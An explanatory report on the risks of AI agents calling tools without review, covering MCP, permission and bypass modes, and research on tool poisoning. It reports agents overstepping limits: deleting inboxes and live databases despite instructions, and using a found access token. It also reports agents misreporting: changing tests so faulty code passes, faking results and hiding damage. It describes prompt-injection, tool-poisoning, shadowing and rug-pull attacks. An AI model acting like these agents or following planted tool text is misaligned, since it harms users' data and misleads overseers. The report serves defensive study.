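# Risks of AI agents that call tools without anyone reviewing definitions, inputs or outputs

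## How an agent calls tools and where a person can check

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools in a loop, using each result to choose the next step. A tool can do nearly anything a program can, such as read a file, search a mailbox, query a database or send a payment. The broadest tool in common use is the shell, which runs whatever command the agent writes. Willison (2025) points out in *Designing agentic loops* that an agent with a shell can do anything its user could do by typing commands.

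Tool calls need review because an agent's mistake can delete a folder or send a customer list to a stranger, while a chatbot's mistake produces a wrong sentence on a screen. Agent products can therefore ask the user before a call runs, but they also let the user turn these requests off. Whoever sets up an agent has to decide which calls may run without review, and needs to know what a person can check in order to decide sensibly.

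Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which a separate program, the MCP server, offers tools to any agent that connects to it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, donated MCP to a fund under the Linux Foundation. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot are among the products that have adopted it, according to Anthropic, as reported by the trade news site TechInformed. MCP's main developer kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That post introduced the current version of the specification, dated 28 July 2026. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to the release schedule that Model Context Protocol published in November. Agents also have built-in tools, usually including the shell, that do not go through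 MCP, but the steps happen in much the same order.

### A weather lookup, step by step

Three programs take part. The model only produces text. The harness is the program around the model that runs its calls; Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is one, and the code editor Visual Studio Code contains others. The MCP server does the actual work. (MCP's own documents call the harness a "host" and use "client" for the part of it that talks to one server, so a client's duties are duties of the harness.)

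The lookup starts before the user has asked anything. The harness requests a list of tools, and the server replies with a definition of each one. The tools page of the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, has a weather tool as its running example. Without most of the JSON notation, the definition, the input and the output look like this:

```
Definition
  name           get_weather
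  description    Get current weather information for a location
  input schema   location: text, required (a city name or zip code)

Input
  location       New York

Output
  text           Current weather in New York: 72°F, partly cloudy
```

The name identifies the tool, and the model reads the description to learn what the tool is for. The input schema defines the form of the arguments, in this case one required piece of text. A server may add a title and icons for people, an output schema that defines the form of the result, and annotations, which are short claims about how the tool behaves (for example, that it is read-only). A user may therefore see little more than a title in a menu, while the model works from a description that can be much longer.

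The harness collects the definitions from every server the user has connected, as Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes, and adds them to the model's context, which is the text the model reads whenever it writes. When the user asks about the weather in New York, the model picks `get_weather` and writes an input. The model cannot run the call itself, so nothing has happened in the outside world yet. The harness intercepts the call, sends the input to the right server and adds the output to the conversation. The model reads that output and either answers the user or calls another tool.

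A person could check the tool's definition before the model reads it, the input before the harness sends it, and the output before the model reads it. Whoever built the server wrote the definition, and the model wrote the input. The output may come from someone else, since a tool that fetches web pages or email returns whatever strangers have written there.

Every call has its own inputs and outputs, but the harness fetches tool definitions only occasionally and keeps them between calls. In the specification's example, the server marks its list of tools as fresh for five minutes, after which the harness may fetch a new copy. The definition the model receives may therefore differ from the one a person read when connecting the server.

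### Why a call may be dangerous

A tool call that looks up the temperature in New York doesn't need human review, but an agent can delete a database through the same mechanism. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* groups the reasons an agent might do something this destructive into four categories.

- Overreach: the agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would allow, for instance by using a password it happened to find.
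- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges what an action will touch, and takes a shared resource for a test copy.
- Prompt injection: someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them in place of the user's.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own. When it launched auto mode in March 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it.

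Prompt injection works because the model receives everything as text in one context, including the user's request, the tool definitions and the contents of the last web page it read. Models follow instructions that they find in content and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's, according to a post about tool annotations by Model Context Protocol (2026). An attacker may plant text in an email, a calendar event or a file, or in a tool's definition, which is known as tool poisoning.

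The four causes appear at different points. Overreach and honest mistakes involve no attacker, so the input can be wrong even when the definition and output are accurate. Prompt injection enters through a definition or an output and usually causes harm through the input of a later call. Anthropic concludes that the defense is the same in all four cases, which is to block the action. The input is therefore the only place where a single check could catch any of them.

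A tool call can be hard to check even when a person sees it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to cancel a job on a computing cluster. The agent searched the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A reviewer who saw only the deletion command would have thought it was what the user had requested. To see the problem, the reviewer would have to know that the agent had guessed which job the user meant, and that the job might belong to someone else.

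### What the specification asks at each point

In the specification, as in other internet standards, MUST in capitals marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. The distinction matters here because nearly all the provisions on review use SHOULD.

The exception is that a harness MUST treat a tool's annotations, which are part of its definition, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Four of these annotations are yes-or-no hints about whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. If a server omits any of them, the default is the riskier answer. But a server can also give false answers. Model Context Protocol notes that a tool labeled read-only can still delete the user's files.

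During the original design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what use a harness could make of an annotation it cannot trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted harnesses to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each harness decide how much weight to give it.

A partial answer to Spahr-Summers's question is that believing a warning is safer than believing a reassurance, because a false warning only makes the user click once more, while a false reassurance may lead to lost files. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent Codex always requires approval for a tool labeled destructive, even if the tool is also labeled read-only.

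This one firm rule covers only annotations, whereas the model acts on the description. For the rest of the definition, the specification recommends only that the application make clear which tools the model can use, and a list of names would satisfy that. The rule also depends on how a harness decides which servers to trust. In March 2026 Model Context Protocol observed that most harnesses treated installation as the sign of trust and drew no further distinctions. If every installed server counts as trusted, the rule would rarely apply.

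The harness SHOULD show inputs to the user before it calls the server, with the stated aim of avoiding malicious or accidental data leaks. It SHOULD also ask for confirmation of "sensitive operations", a term the tools page doesn't define. Showing inputs is useful even for a tool that changes nothing, such as the weather tool. Its location field accepts any text, so an agent under an attacker's influence could write part of the user's address book there, and the call would still fit the schema. A person would notice this if they saw the input, but not if they saw only that the agent was using the weather tool.

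The harness SHOULD validate results before passing them to the model, and if the server has supplied an output schema, the harness SHOULD check the result against it. The schema check covers only form. It can confirm that the temperature is a number, but the field for weather conditions is free text, so a planted instruction would pass just as "partly cloudy" does. The specification is stricter for servers, which MUST validate the inputs they receive and sanitize the outputs they return. This helps when the server's operator is honest and careful, but a hostile server will not sanitize its own output, and the protocol gives the harness no way to check whether it did.

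The MCP specification recommends that there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can refuse a call, but the same page states that the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". A harness can therefore comply with MCP whether it requests approval before every call, once a day or never.

The overview page of the Model Context Protocol specification, in a draft from June 2026, states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This sounds stricter, but the "must" is in lower case, and the page gives such words their formal meaning only in capitals. The page also states that MCP cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level. The TechInformed article notes the same limit in the latest specification, and adds that the US National Security Agency also attributes much of the risk to how developers implement the protocol.

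Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), the official page for the November 2025 version, contains the same review duties in the same words, so the latest version did not change them. The July release did make one kind of check easier to build. A server can now respond to a call by requesting something from the user first, such as a confirmation, and the harness then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. In Model Context Protocol's release post, the head of product at Supabase, a database hosting company, looks forward to asking users this way before a query deletes data. However, the server decides whether to ask, so this check does not protect users from a malicious server.

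### The settings that users meet

The protocol leaves it to the harness to ask the user for approval, so what the user sees depends on the product. The main settings are similar across products but have different names.

| Setting | Who judges a call before it runs | Claude Code | Visual Studio Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | The user | Manual | Manual permissions | On-request approval |
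| Automated review | A model | Auto mode | Assisted permissions | Auto-review |
| Bypass mode | Nobody | Bypass permissions | Allow all | Full access |

Even in the top row, a person is not asked about every call. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, but it reads ordinary files without asking. By default, Codex edits files and runs commands in the user's working folder without asking, and needs approval only to edit files elsewhere or use the network. Codex can do this because it also has a sandbox, a limit that the operating system places on which files and networks a command can touch once it runs. The sandbox is separate from the permission setting, which determines whether anyone looks at the call.

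Allow rules let a class of calls skip the prompt. Most users probably create them for convenience, by choosing "always allow" when a prompt keeps appearing. The scope of the rule then matters more than the call that prompted it. According to Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, a rule can cover one exact command, every command that starts the same way, a website, a file or a whole folder, and it can last for a session or indefinitely. Claude Code also has deny rules, which block matching calls in every mode, including bypass.

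Under automated review, a second model reviews tool calls in place of the user. If it flags a call, Visual Studio Code prompts the user to decide, whereas Claude Code normally refuses the call and lets the agent try another approach. Whether a user or a model reviews calls by default also depends on the product. By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started with automated review by default, both in the terminal and in Claude's extension for Visual Studio Code. Visual Studio Code's own Copilot sessions still started with manual permissions, and according to OpenAI's June documentation, Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default.

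In bypass mode, nobody reviews the agent's tool calls. Willison calls it "YOLO mode", and the name now appears in commands in Codex and Visual Studio Code. Willison lists three risks of running an agent unattended in this mode: commands that destroy things the user cares about, theft of files or secrets, and use of the machine to attack somebody else. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the mode offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions, and recommends it only in isolated environments such as a container without internet access.

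The products differ somewhat in which safeguards they remove. Full access in Codex turns off both the sandbox and the prompts, while Allow all in Visual Studio Code leaves an enabled sandbox in place. Even in bypass mode, Claude Code prompts the user before running a few drastic commands, such as deleting the user's home directory, and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. Recent versions let the user turn this prompt off too.

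Nearly all of these settings act on the input. A permission prompt shows the call that the agent is about to make. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol project knew of no harness that displayed the tool's annotations beside the call, so even an honest server's warning would not have reached the person deciding whether to approve it. Visual Studio Code handles output separately, so a user can let a tool run without approval but still review its result before it is added to the conversation. Claude Code scans incoming results and flags suspicious content before the model reads it.

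## How often agents run unchecked and what harm has been reported

Many people let agents run without permission prompts. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 62% of users have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command at least once. By June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code in a terminal had written an allow rule for the shell.

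The 25% figure comes closest to measuring unchecked work, although users can change the mode during a session and the figure excludes unattended runs started by scripts. The 62% figure is a much looser measure because it counts users who always work in bypass mode together with those who clicked "don't ask again" once. According to Anthropic's documentation, that click applies permanently, but only to one command in one project folder.

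Allow rules vary as much. A rule for a command that lists the files in a folder is harmless, but 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python or Node to run with any arguments. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so an agent with such a rule can delete files through a Python script even if it would need approval to use the delete command. If both percentages are shares of all terminal users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone who has written a shell rule has one that lets any code run. The share of users with shell rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

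Few of these users are likely to have meant to allow everything. UpGuard, a security company that collected 18,470 Claude configuration files from public GitHub repositories, points out that a standing rule has to cover slight variations of a command the user keeps approving. Claude Code may therefore suggest a rule that allows the command with any arguments. A user who accepts such a rule in order to run one Python script has given Claude Code permission to run any Python script.

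These figures predate 14 August 2026, when Anthropic began making automated review the default, and the share of bypass sessions may have fallen since. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch. Automated review suspends allow rules broad enough to run any code until the user leaves that mode. Anthropic published the figures to justify the new default, so it had a reason to choose striking ones.

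People also rely on auto-approval more as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, new users auto-approved everything in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have partly replaced approving actions with watching the agent, which works only if damage happens slowly enough for them to stop it.

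OpenAI has published less about Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that frustrated users switch to Full Access, but give no number. In OpenAI's internal traffic, they found a "sizable minority" of users who allowed every command beginning with "python", and one configuration file that always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself in bypass mode. By April 2026, most Codex Desktop use inside OpenAI ran under automated review. That share is measured in tokens (the units of text a model processes) and covers only an AI company's staff, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 25%.

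Trębacz and colleagues also give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have needed a person's approval in manual mode. A Codex user who answers every prompt may therefore review only about 7% of the agent's actions and depend on the sandbox for the rest.

### What 290 public reports describe

The broadest evidence on what goes wrong comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which collected 290 public reports of damage to files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, the public bug reports that users file with software developers. The others came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The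 study counted each event once and excluded cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, in which somebody demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 as weaknesses, meaning flaws that nobody had shown to cause damage. They read 100 reports and defined the categories, then had an agent label all 290. They compared its labels with their own on the first 100 and reviewed the rest by hand. Another team might well categorize a few reports differently, but the large differences between categories should remain.

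The damage figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, but each percentage excludes reports that lack the relevant detail. Agents overwrote or otherwise damaged files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39%, and leaked secrets such as passwords and access keys in 17%. Overwriting includes emptying files and replacing real data with invented data. It may be harder to notice than deletion because the file is still in place under the same name.

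In 42% of reports, the harm extended beyond the agent's project folder. It affected system files in 15%, the user's other files in 14% and secrets in 13%. Confining agents to the project folder would prevent much of this, but it would also block legitimate work, because programs keep their settings elsewhere and package managers install software into shared folders. One agent installing an MCP server corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, so the user lost the configuration and access tokens for every server.

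Agents rarely reported the damage. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and one agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. The agent recognized the harm and apologized in 21% of cases, and gave a false account in 11%, such as by producing fake test results or inventing recovery steps. A user who skipped the prompts and relied on the agent's closing summary would have missed most of the damage in these reports.

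In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, users could not fully recover, with 23% ending in total loss of the data and 17% in partial loss. Recovery was easy in 31%, often because the project was under version control, which keeps earlier copies of each file. It took substantial effort in the remaining 29%. A leaked password counts as a permanent loss because changing it does not take back any information the recipient already accessed with it.

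Zhong and colleagues then assigned causes to all 290 reports. One report can have several causes, so the counts overlap.

| Where the cause lies | Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (168 reports) | Wrong action | 130 | Deletes files that the user wanted to archive |
| | Instructions not followed | 56 | Loses an instruction during a long session |
| | Prompt injection | 21 | Follows text planted in a web page and leaks a secret |
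| Harness (218 reports) | Safeguard failed | 147 | Blocks one way of reading a file but not another |
| | Policy too rigid | 130 | Allows every change inside the project folder |
| User (105 reports) | Auto-approval | 80 | Turns off prompts to avoid answering hundreds |
| | Uninformative prompt | 31 | Approves a script without seeing what it does |

Most of the reported problems did not involve an attacker. In 76 of the wrong actions, the agent pursued a goal the user had not set, for example by changing a test so that faulty code would pass. In another 50, the agent went beyond the task. One agent that was supposed to delete only its own files deleted all of the project's code. In 27, the agent misused the tool. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because the shell reads "~" as that directory.

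Prompt injection may be more common than the 21 reports suggest. An owner will probably notice if an agent deletes a folder, but a stolen key can leave no trace on the owner's machine. In 8% of the cases where it is known whether the affected user noticed, the user never did, and security researchers made these cases public.

The harness has the highest count, partly because the reports are GitHub issues, which people file to complain about software that its developers can fix, such as a harness. Harnesses put detailed rules on their built-in tools for reading and editing files, but in 77 reports the agent could get around such rules through the shell. In 52, a filter checked the text of a command but missed its effect. In 41, a sandbox either blocked legitimate work or left valuable files within reach. One user of the code editor Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent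 could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Auto-approval contributed to 80 reports, or 28%. Zhong and colleagues think that users accept the risk because the alternative is hundreds of prompts per session. In the 31 reports with uninformative prompts, the harness did ask, but it showed a command and not what the command would do to the user's files. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file, and the prompt displayed a long shell script along with an offer to stop asking about that kind of edit. A short command can be just as opaque, since a prompt to run a setup script shows nothing of the code inside it. (Zhong and colleagues went on to build a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them.)

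In the other 185 reports, the researchers did not count the user's review as a cause. Many of these calls presumably ran because the harness never prompted the user to review them, so turning prompts on would not have been enough.

### Why the reports give no rate of harm

Users can't estimate from these numbers how likely their next session is to go wrong. They would need a count of harmful sessions and a count of all sessions, and public reports provide neither. A case enters the collection only if somebody notices the harm, writes about it publicly, and uses words that a researcher searches for. Nobody outside the vendors knows how many sessions ended without damage. Anthropic has published shares of harmful sessions, but only among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged.

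The same problem undermines comparisons between products. Claude Code has 97 reports and Copilot has 28, but Claude Code may have had more sessions in which agents ran shell commands, or its users may be more inclined to file issues. Auto-approval may still add risk even though its share of reports (28%) is close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode (25%). The two figures aren't comparable, because the reports cover 13 harnesses over two years, many reporters probably never mentioned their settings, and 83 of the reports describe a flaw without any harmful session.

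People report some incidents more than others, which also biases the percentages, sometimes in a predictable direction. They are more likely to write about a lost dissertation than about a file they restored in a minute, so 40% is probably too high an estimate of how often damage is permanent. The 83% of users who noticed the harm immediately is probably too high as well, since users who notice nothing have nothing to report. The study is good evidence of what can go wrong and how.

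### An inbox deleted despite an instruction to ask first

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, let an agent called OpenClaw go through her email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

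According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses a long conversation because the model's context is full. The condensed version no longer contained the instruction to wait. Zhong and colleagues found the same cause in 28 of their reports, and note that a better model alone would not fix it, because the model can't follow an instruction it no longer receives. Yue wasn't certain that this was the full explanation. She had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one.

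Yue had asked for confirmation, but only in a message to the model. The missing check was a permission prompt that the harness would enforce regardless of what the model had read. Yan (2026) likewise concludes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit.

Yue was watching the agent and sent messages from her phone ordering it to stop, but the deletions continued until she ran to the computer and killed the processes (Krebs on Security, 2026). Afterwards the agent apologized and wrote a "hard rule" into its memory to get approval before acting. That rule is also text for a model to read, so it may fail in the same way, or the model may ignore it, as happened in 38 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied.

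Some retellings exaggerate the loss. In *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, Ahmed (2026) quotes researcher Kate Crawford as saying the agent deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central does not mention whether Yue recovered the emails.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying it out. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. As in Yue's case, these instructions did not stop the agent. It also had access to the live database during what was supposed to be development work.

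The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin got the data back. SFist (2025) reports that Replit later confirmed the data had been restored from backup and attributed the agent's claim to hallucination. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and live databases, which would protect the live data even when an agent ignores its instructions.

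In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes a loss in February 2026 that happened while he was following the agent's work. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a site with online courses, and was using Claude Code to set up a second website on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and records what it has built in a "state file". Claude had advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he rejected this advice to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

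The state file was on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform found no record of any infrastructure and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. It then wrote that removing the duplicates through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this was logical and let it run the command, which deleted the platform's database, network, servers and automatic backups.

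Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the database would not have been deleted if Grigorev had checked what the final command would remove. The command looked right, and he had missed the earlier change of state file that made it dangerous. Terraform can list the resources it will remove and wait for confirmation, but by Grigorev's account the command ran with automatic approval. AWS found a copy of the database that he could not see in his account and restored it after 24 hours. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev now reads every Terraform plan himself and no longer lets agents run the commands.

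Two months later, on 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. To fix it, the agent searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, with a single request that took nine seconds.

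PocketOS had instructed the agent not to run destructive commands unless asked, and Crane mentions no permission prompt before the request. A prompt might not have stopped the request, which identified the volume only by a string of characters and did not show that it held live data. A reviewer could still have noticed that a task in a test environment gave the agent no reason to delete storage.

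Railway did not check such requests itself. In Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway acknowledges that a deletion through its programming interface took effect at once, while the same deletion on its website could be undone for 48 hours. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete data. He complains that Railway offers no way to limit what a token can do. Abdelwahab replies that tokens with narrower permissions did exist, but concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious.

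The loss looked permanent for a weekend. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, and on Saturday morning customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reports that Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Railway now also applies the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface.

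## Checking tool definitions before connecting a tool and after it changes

Crane had created a token without knowing that it could delete data, and people who connect an MCP server often know as little about its tools. They may see only a list of names, while the model receives a description of every tool, and the protocol doesn't limit the length or content of these descriptions, as Shaikh and Montaruli point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026).

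The model reads every tool description it receives, including those of tools it never calls, because it needs them to choose between tools. These descriptions work as instructions even when nobody intends harm. For example, an honest description may include advice to look up a customer's number before issuing a refund, and the tool works better if the model follows it.

*TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) gives a commercial example involving two MCP servers, Context7 and Exa, which each offer a tool for looking up programming documentation. Exa's description praises the tool's results and urges the model to use it for any coding task. The model may call Exa's tool even when a user asks for Context7 by name.

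In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs disclosed that attackers can do this deliberately, and called it tool poisoning. Its demonstration made Claude Desktop and Cursor leak data. The harm often comes through a different tool from the poisoned one. For instance, a calculator's description might lead an agent to send a password file through the user's own mail tool. A user who watched only the calculator would notice nothing, since the agent might never call it.

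Invariant Labs also named two variants, according to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026). In tool shadowing, one server's definition changes how the agent uses another server's tool. In a "rug pull", the definition changes after the user has approved it. Whoever runs the server can easily do this by returning different text under the same names the next time the harness fetches the tool list. If the harness ties approval to the server or tool name, the user's approval also covers the new text.

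Poisoned tool definitions also occur outside the laboratory. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hasan and colleagues found tool poisoning in 5.5% of the 1,899 open-source MCP servers they examined.

### How often models follow poisoned definitions

A user could skip the review if models reliably ignored instructions planted in tool definitions. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, ran the first large test of whether they do, using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each of the 1,348 test cases paired an ordinary request, such as creating a file, with a poisoned definition. The model received that definition alongside the server's legitimate tools, and the researchers recorded which call it tried to make. They tested 20 model settings, counting some models twice, once with reasoning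 on and once with it off. An attack counted as successful only if the model tried to carry out the harmful action with a legitimate tool, so the poisoned tool never had to run.

On average, 36.5% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. Models hardly ever refused outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the planted text. In 18.9% of the failures, however, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues did not count these calls as successes because a user might notice them, so the definitions influenced the models in more than 36.5% of cases.

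The most successful attacks, which worked in 46.7% of cases, let the agent call the tool the user expected but changed its input, such as the recipient of an email. Attacks that made the agent call an unrelated tool succeeded in 36.7% of cases when the user asked for what the poisoned tool claimed to do, and in 26.7% when the user asked for something else. A reviewer who sees only which tool the agent is using would miss the attacks that change the input.

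In 2025, more capable models were often easier to attack, which Wang and colleagues attribute to better instruction-following. The small model Qwen3-8B followed 14.0% of the poisoned tool definitions with reasoning off and 41.8% with reasoning on.

This pattern mostly doesn't hold for the newest models. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models in 12 frameworks, the code libraries developers use to build harnesses. They connected each agent to a legitimate server and a malicious one, planted a secret in its files and logged whether anything reached the attacker's address. Of their 45 attack scenarios, 26 used the tool's description, and the rest used other channels, such as the input schema, annotations or output. The attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time, but the rate varied widely between models.

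| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The overall figure uses a broad definition of success. The planted secret demonstrably reached the attacker in only 255 of the 2,113 attacks counted as successful, or about 2.8% of all valid tests. In most of the others, the agent made the harmful call but the test tool did nothing with it. A real attacker's tool would have acted on the call, so the broad definition seems reasonable for judging the models.

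The fall from 36.5% to 22.9% isn't good evidence of a year's progress, because the choice of attacks must matter a great deal. DeepSeek-R1 followed 70.9% of the attacks in MCPTox but 3.6% of those in the 2026 test. Comparisons within the 2026 test are more reliable. The newer Claude models did far better in it than Sonnet 4.5, but Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as its predecessor, so a user can't assume that a newer model is safer. Noticing the attack doesn't help much either. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection in its text and then made the harmful call.

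Better models also help only against attacks that rely on a tool's description. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Of five such attacks, three were less successful on average against the newer models and two were equally successful. Attacks that exploited the protocol still succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases.

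The software around the model adds little protection. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of the frameworks and found that none checked tool descriptions before passing them to the model. Attacks succeeded 23% to 26% of the time in nine of the 12 frameworks. The rate was lower in Pydantic AI (16.6%), mainly because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happened to block some of the attacks. The researchers reported the problem to four vendors in five disclosures, and the vendors rejected all five.

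Huang and colleagues tested seven finished products in November 2025 and concluded, by contrast, that the choice of product matters more than the choice of model. Cursor let all four of their attacks through, while Claude Desktop stopped three and partly stopped the fourth. However, some of the difference between products may come from the models they ran. Cursor chose among several models by default, whereas most of the other products ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers credit many of the blocked attacks to the model's own refusals. Five of the seven products did not scan tool definitions at all, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, scanned them only partially.

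### What to review, in order

Neither the harness nor the model can be relied on to review a server's definitions, so whoever connects the server has to do it. The steps below start with those that take the least effort and end with those that continue for as long as the tool is in use.

| Step | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the publisher | Look-alike servers | An honest publisher whose account someone has taken over |
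| Read the full definition | Instructions unrelated to the tool's purpose | Plausible wording and false claims |
| Compare it with the code | False claims and unsupported instructions | Openly harmful tools, and code the user can't see |
| Enable only the tools needed | Attacks through tools nobody needed | A poisoned tool that the user does need |
| Record the approved version | Later edits to the text or the code | New behavior behind an unchanged definition |
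| Review again on any change | Instructions added after approval | Whatever the first review would also have missed |

The user has to identify a tool's publisher, because models are very bad at it. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 25 types of attack. Attacks using a server that imitated a legitimate one succeeded in 94.8% of trials, and attacks using a look-alike tool succeeded in 58.5%. In a smaller test with four models, look-alike server attacks succeeded just as often when another model scanned definitions and outputs. This makes sense, because a look-alike server can have an ordinary definition. Following a link from the publisher's own website is safer than searching a public directory. One such directory listed more than 18,000 servers by the time of Huang and colleagues' study.

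The reviewer should next read the text that the model will receive, not the summary in a directory. According to Huang and colleagues, Cline and Claude's command-line tool both show tool descriptions on their configuration pages. The reviewer should also check the annotations and each input field's description, since the model may read those too. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, instructions planted in annotations succeeded in 24.3% of cases.

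A reviewer should look for any reference to other tools, files or recipients, and ask whether the tool needs it. Some of these references are legitimate, as when a bank's transfer tool requires an identity check first. If part of a definition is in a language the reviewer doesn't know, that is a good reason to refuse the tool, because attacks that switched language and claimed to be a compliance requirement succeeded in 66.0% of cases. No human reader would see instructions written in invisible characters, but these failed in all 209 tests.

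Simple software can help check definitions. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that searches tool descriptions for suspicious patterns. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. The scanner takes little enough computation to run on every definition, but it missed more than half of the attacks, so a definition that passes may still be poisoned.

### Comparing a definition with the code

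A reviewer can't tell whether a tool's definition is true just by reading it. A reviewer with the source code can check whether the tool does what its definition claims, but few users have the time or skill. Two groups of researchers automated this check in 2026.

*Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026) describes a method in which a model summarizes a tool's code and then looks for anything in the tool's description that the summary doesn't support. A description that tells the agent to read a password file would fail this test if the code only adds two numbers. The paper reports tests on 377 poisoned and 126 harmless tools and compares the method with detectors that use only the description.

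| Method | Sees the code | Poisoned tools missed | Harmless tools flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with code | Yes | 3.5% | 12.7% |
| Small model asked to find injections | No | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| PromptArmor | No | 60.7% | 1.6% |
| DataSentinel, large version | No | 75.1% | 0.8% |

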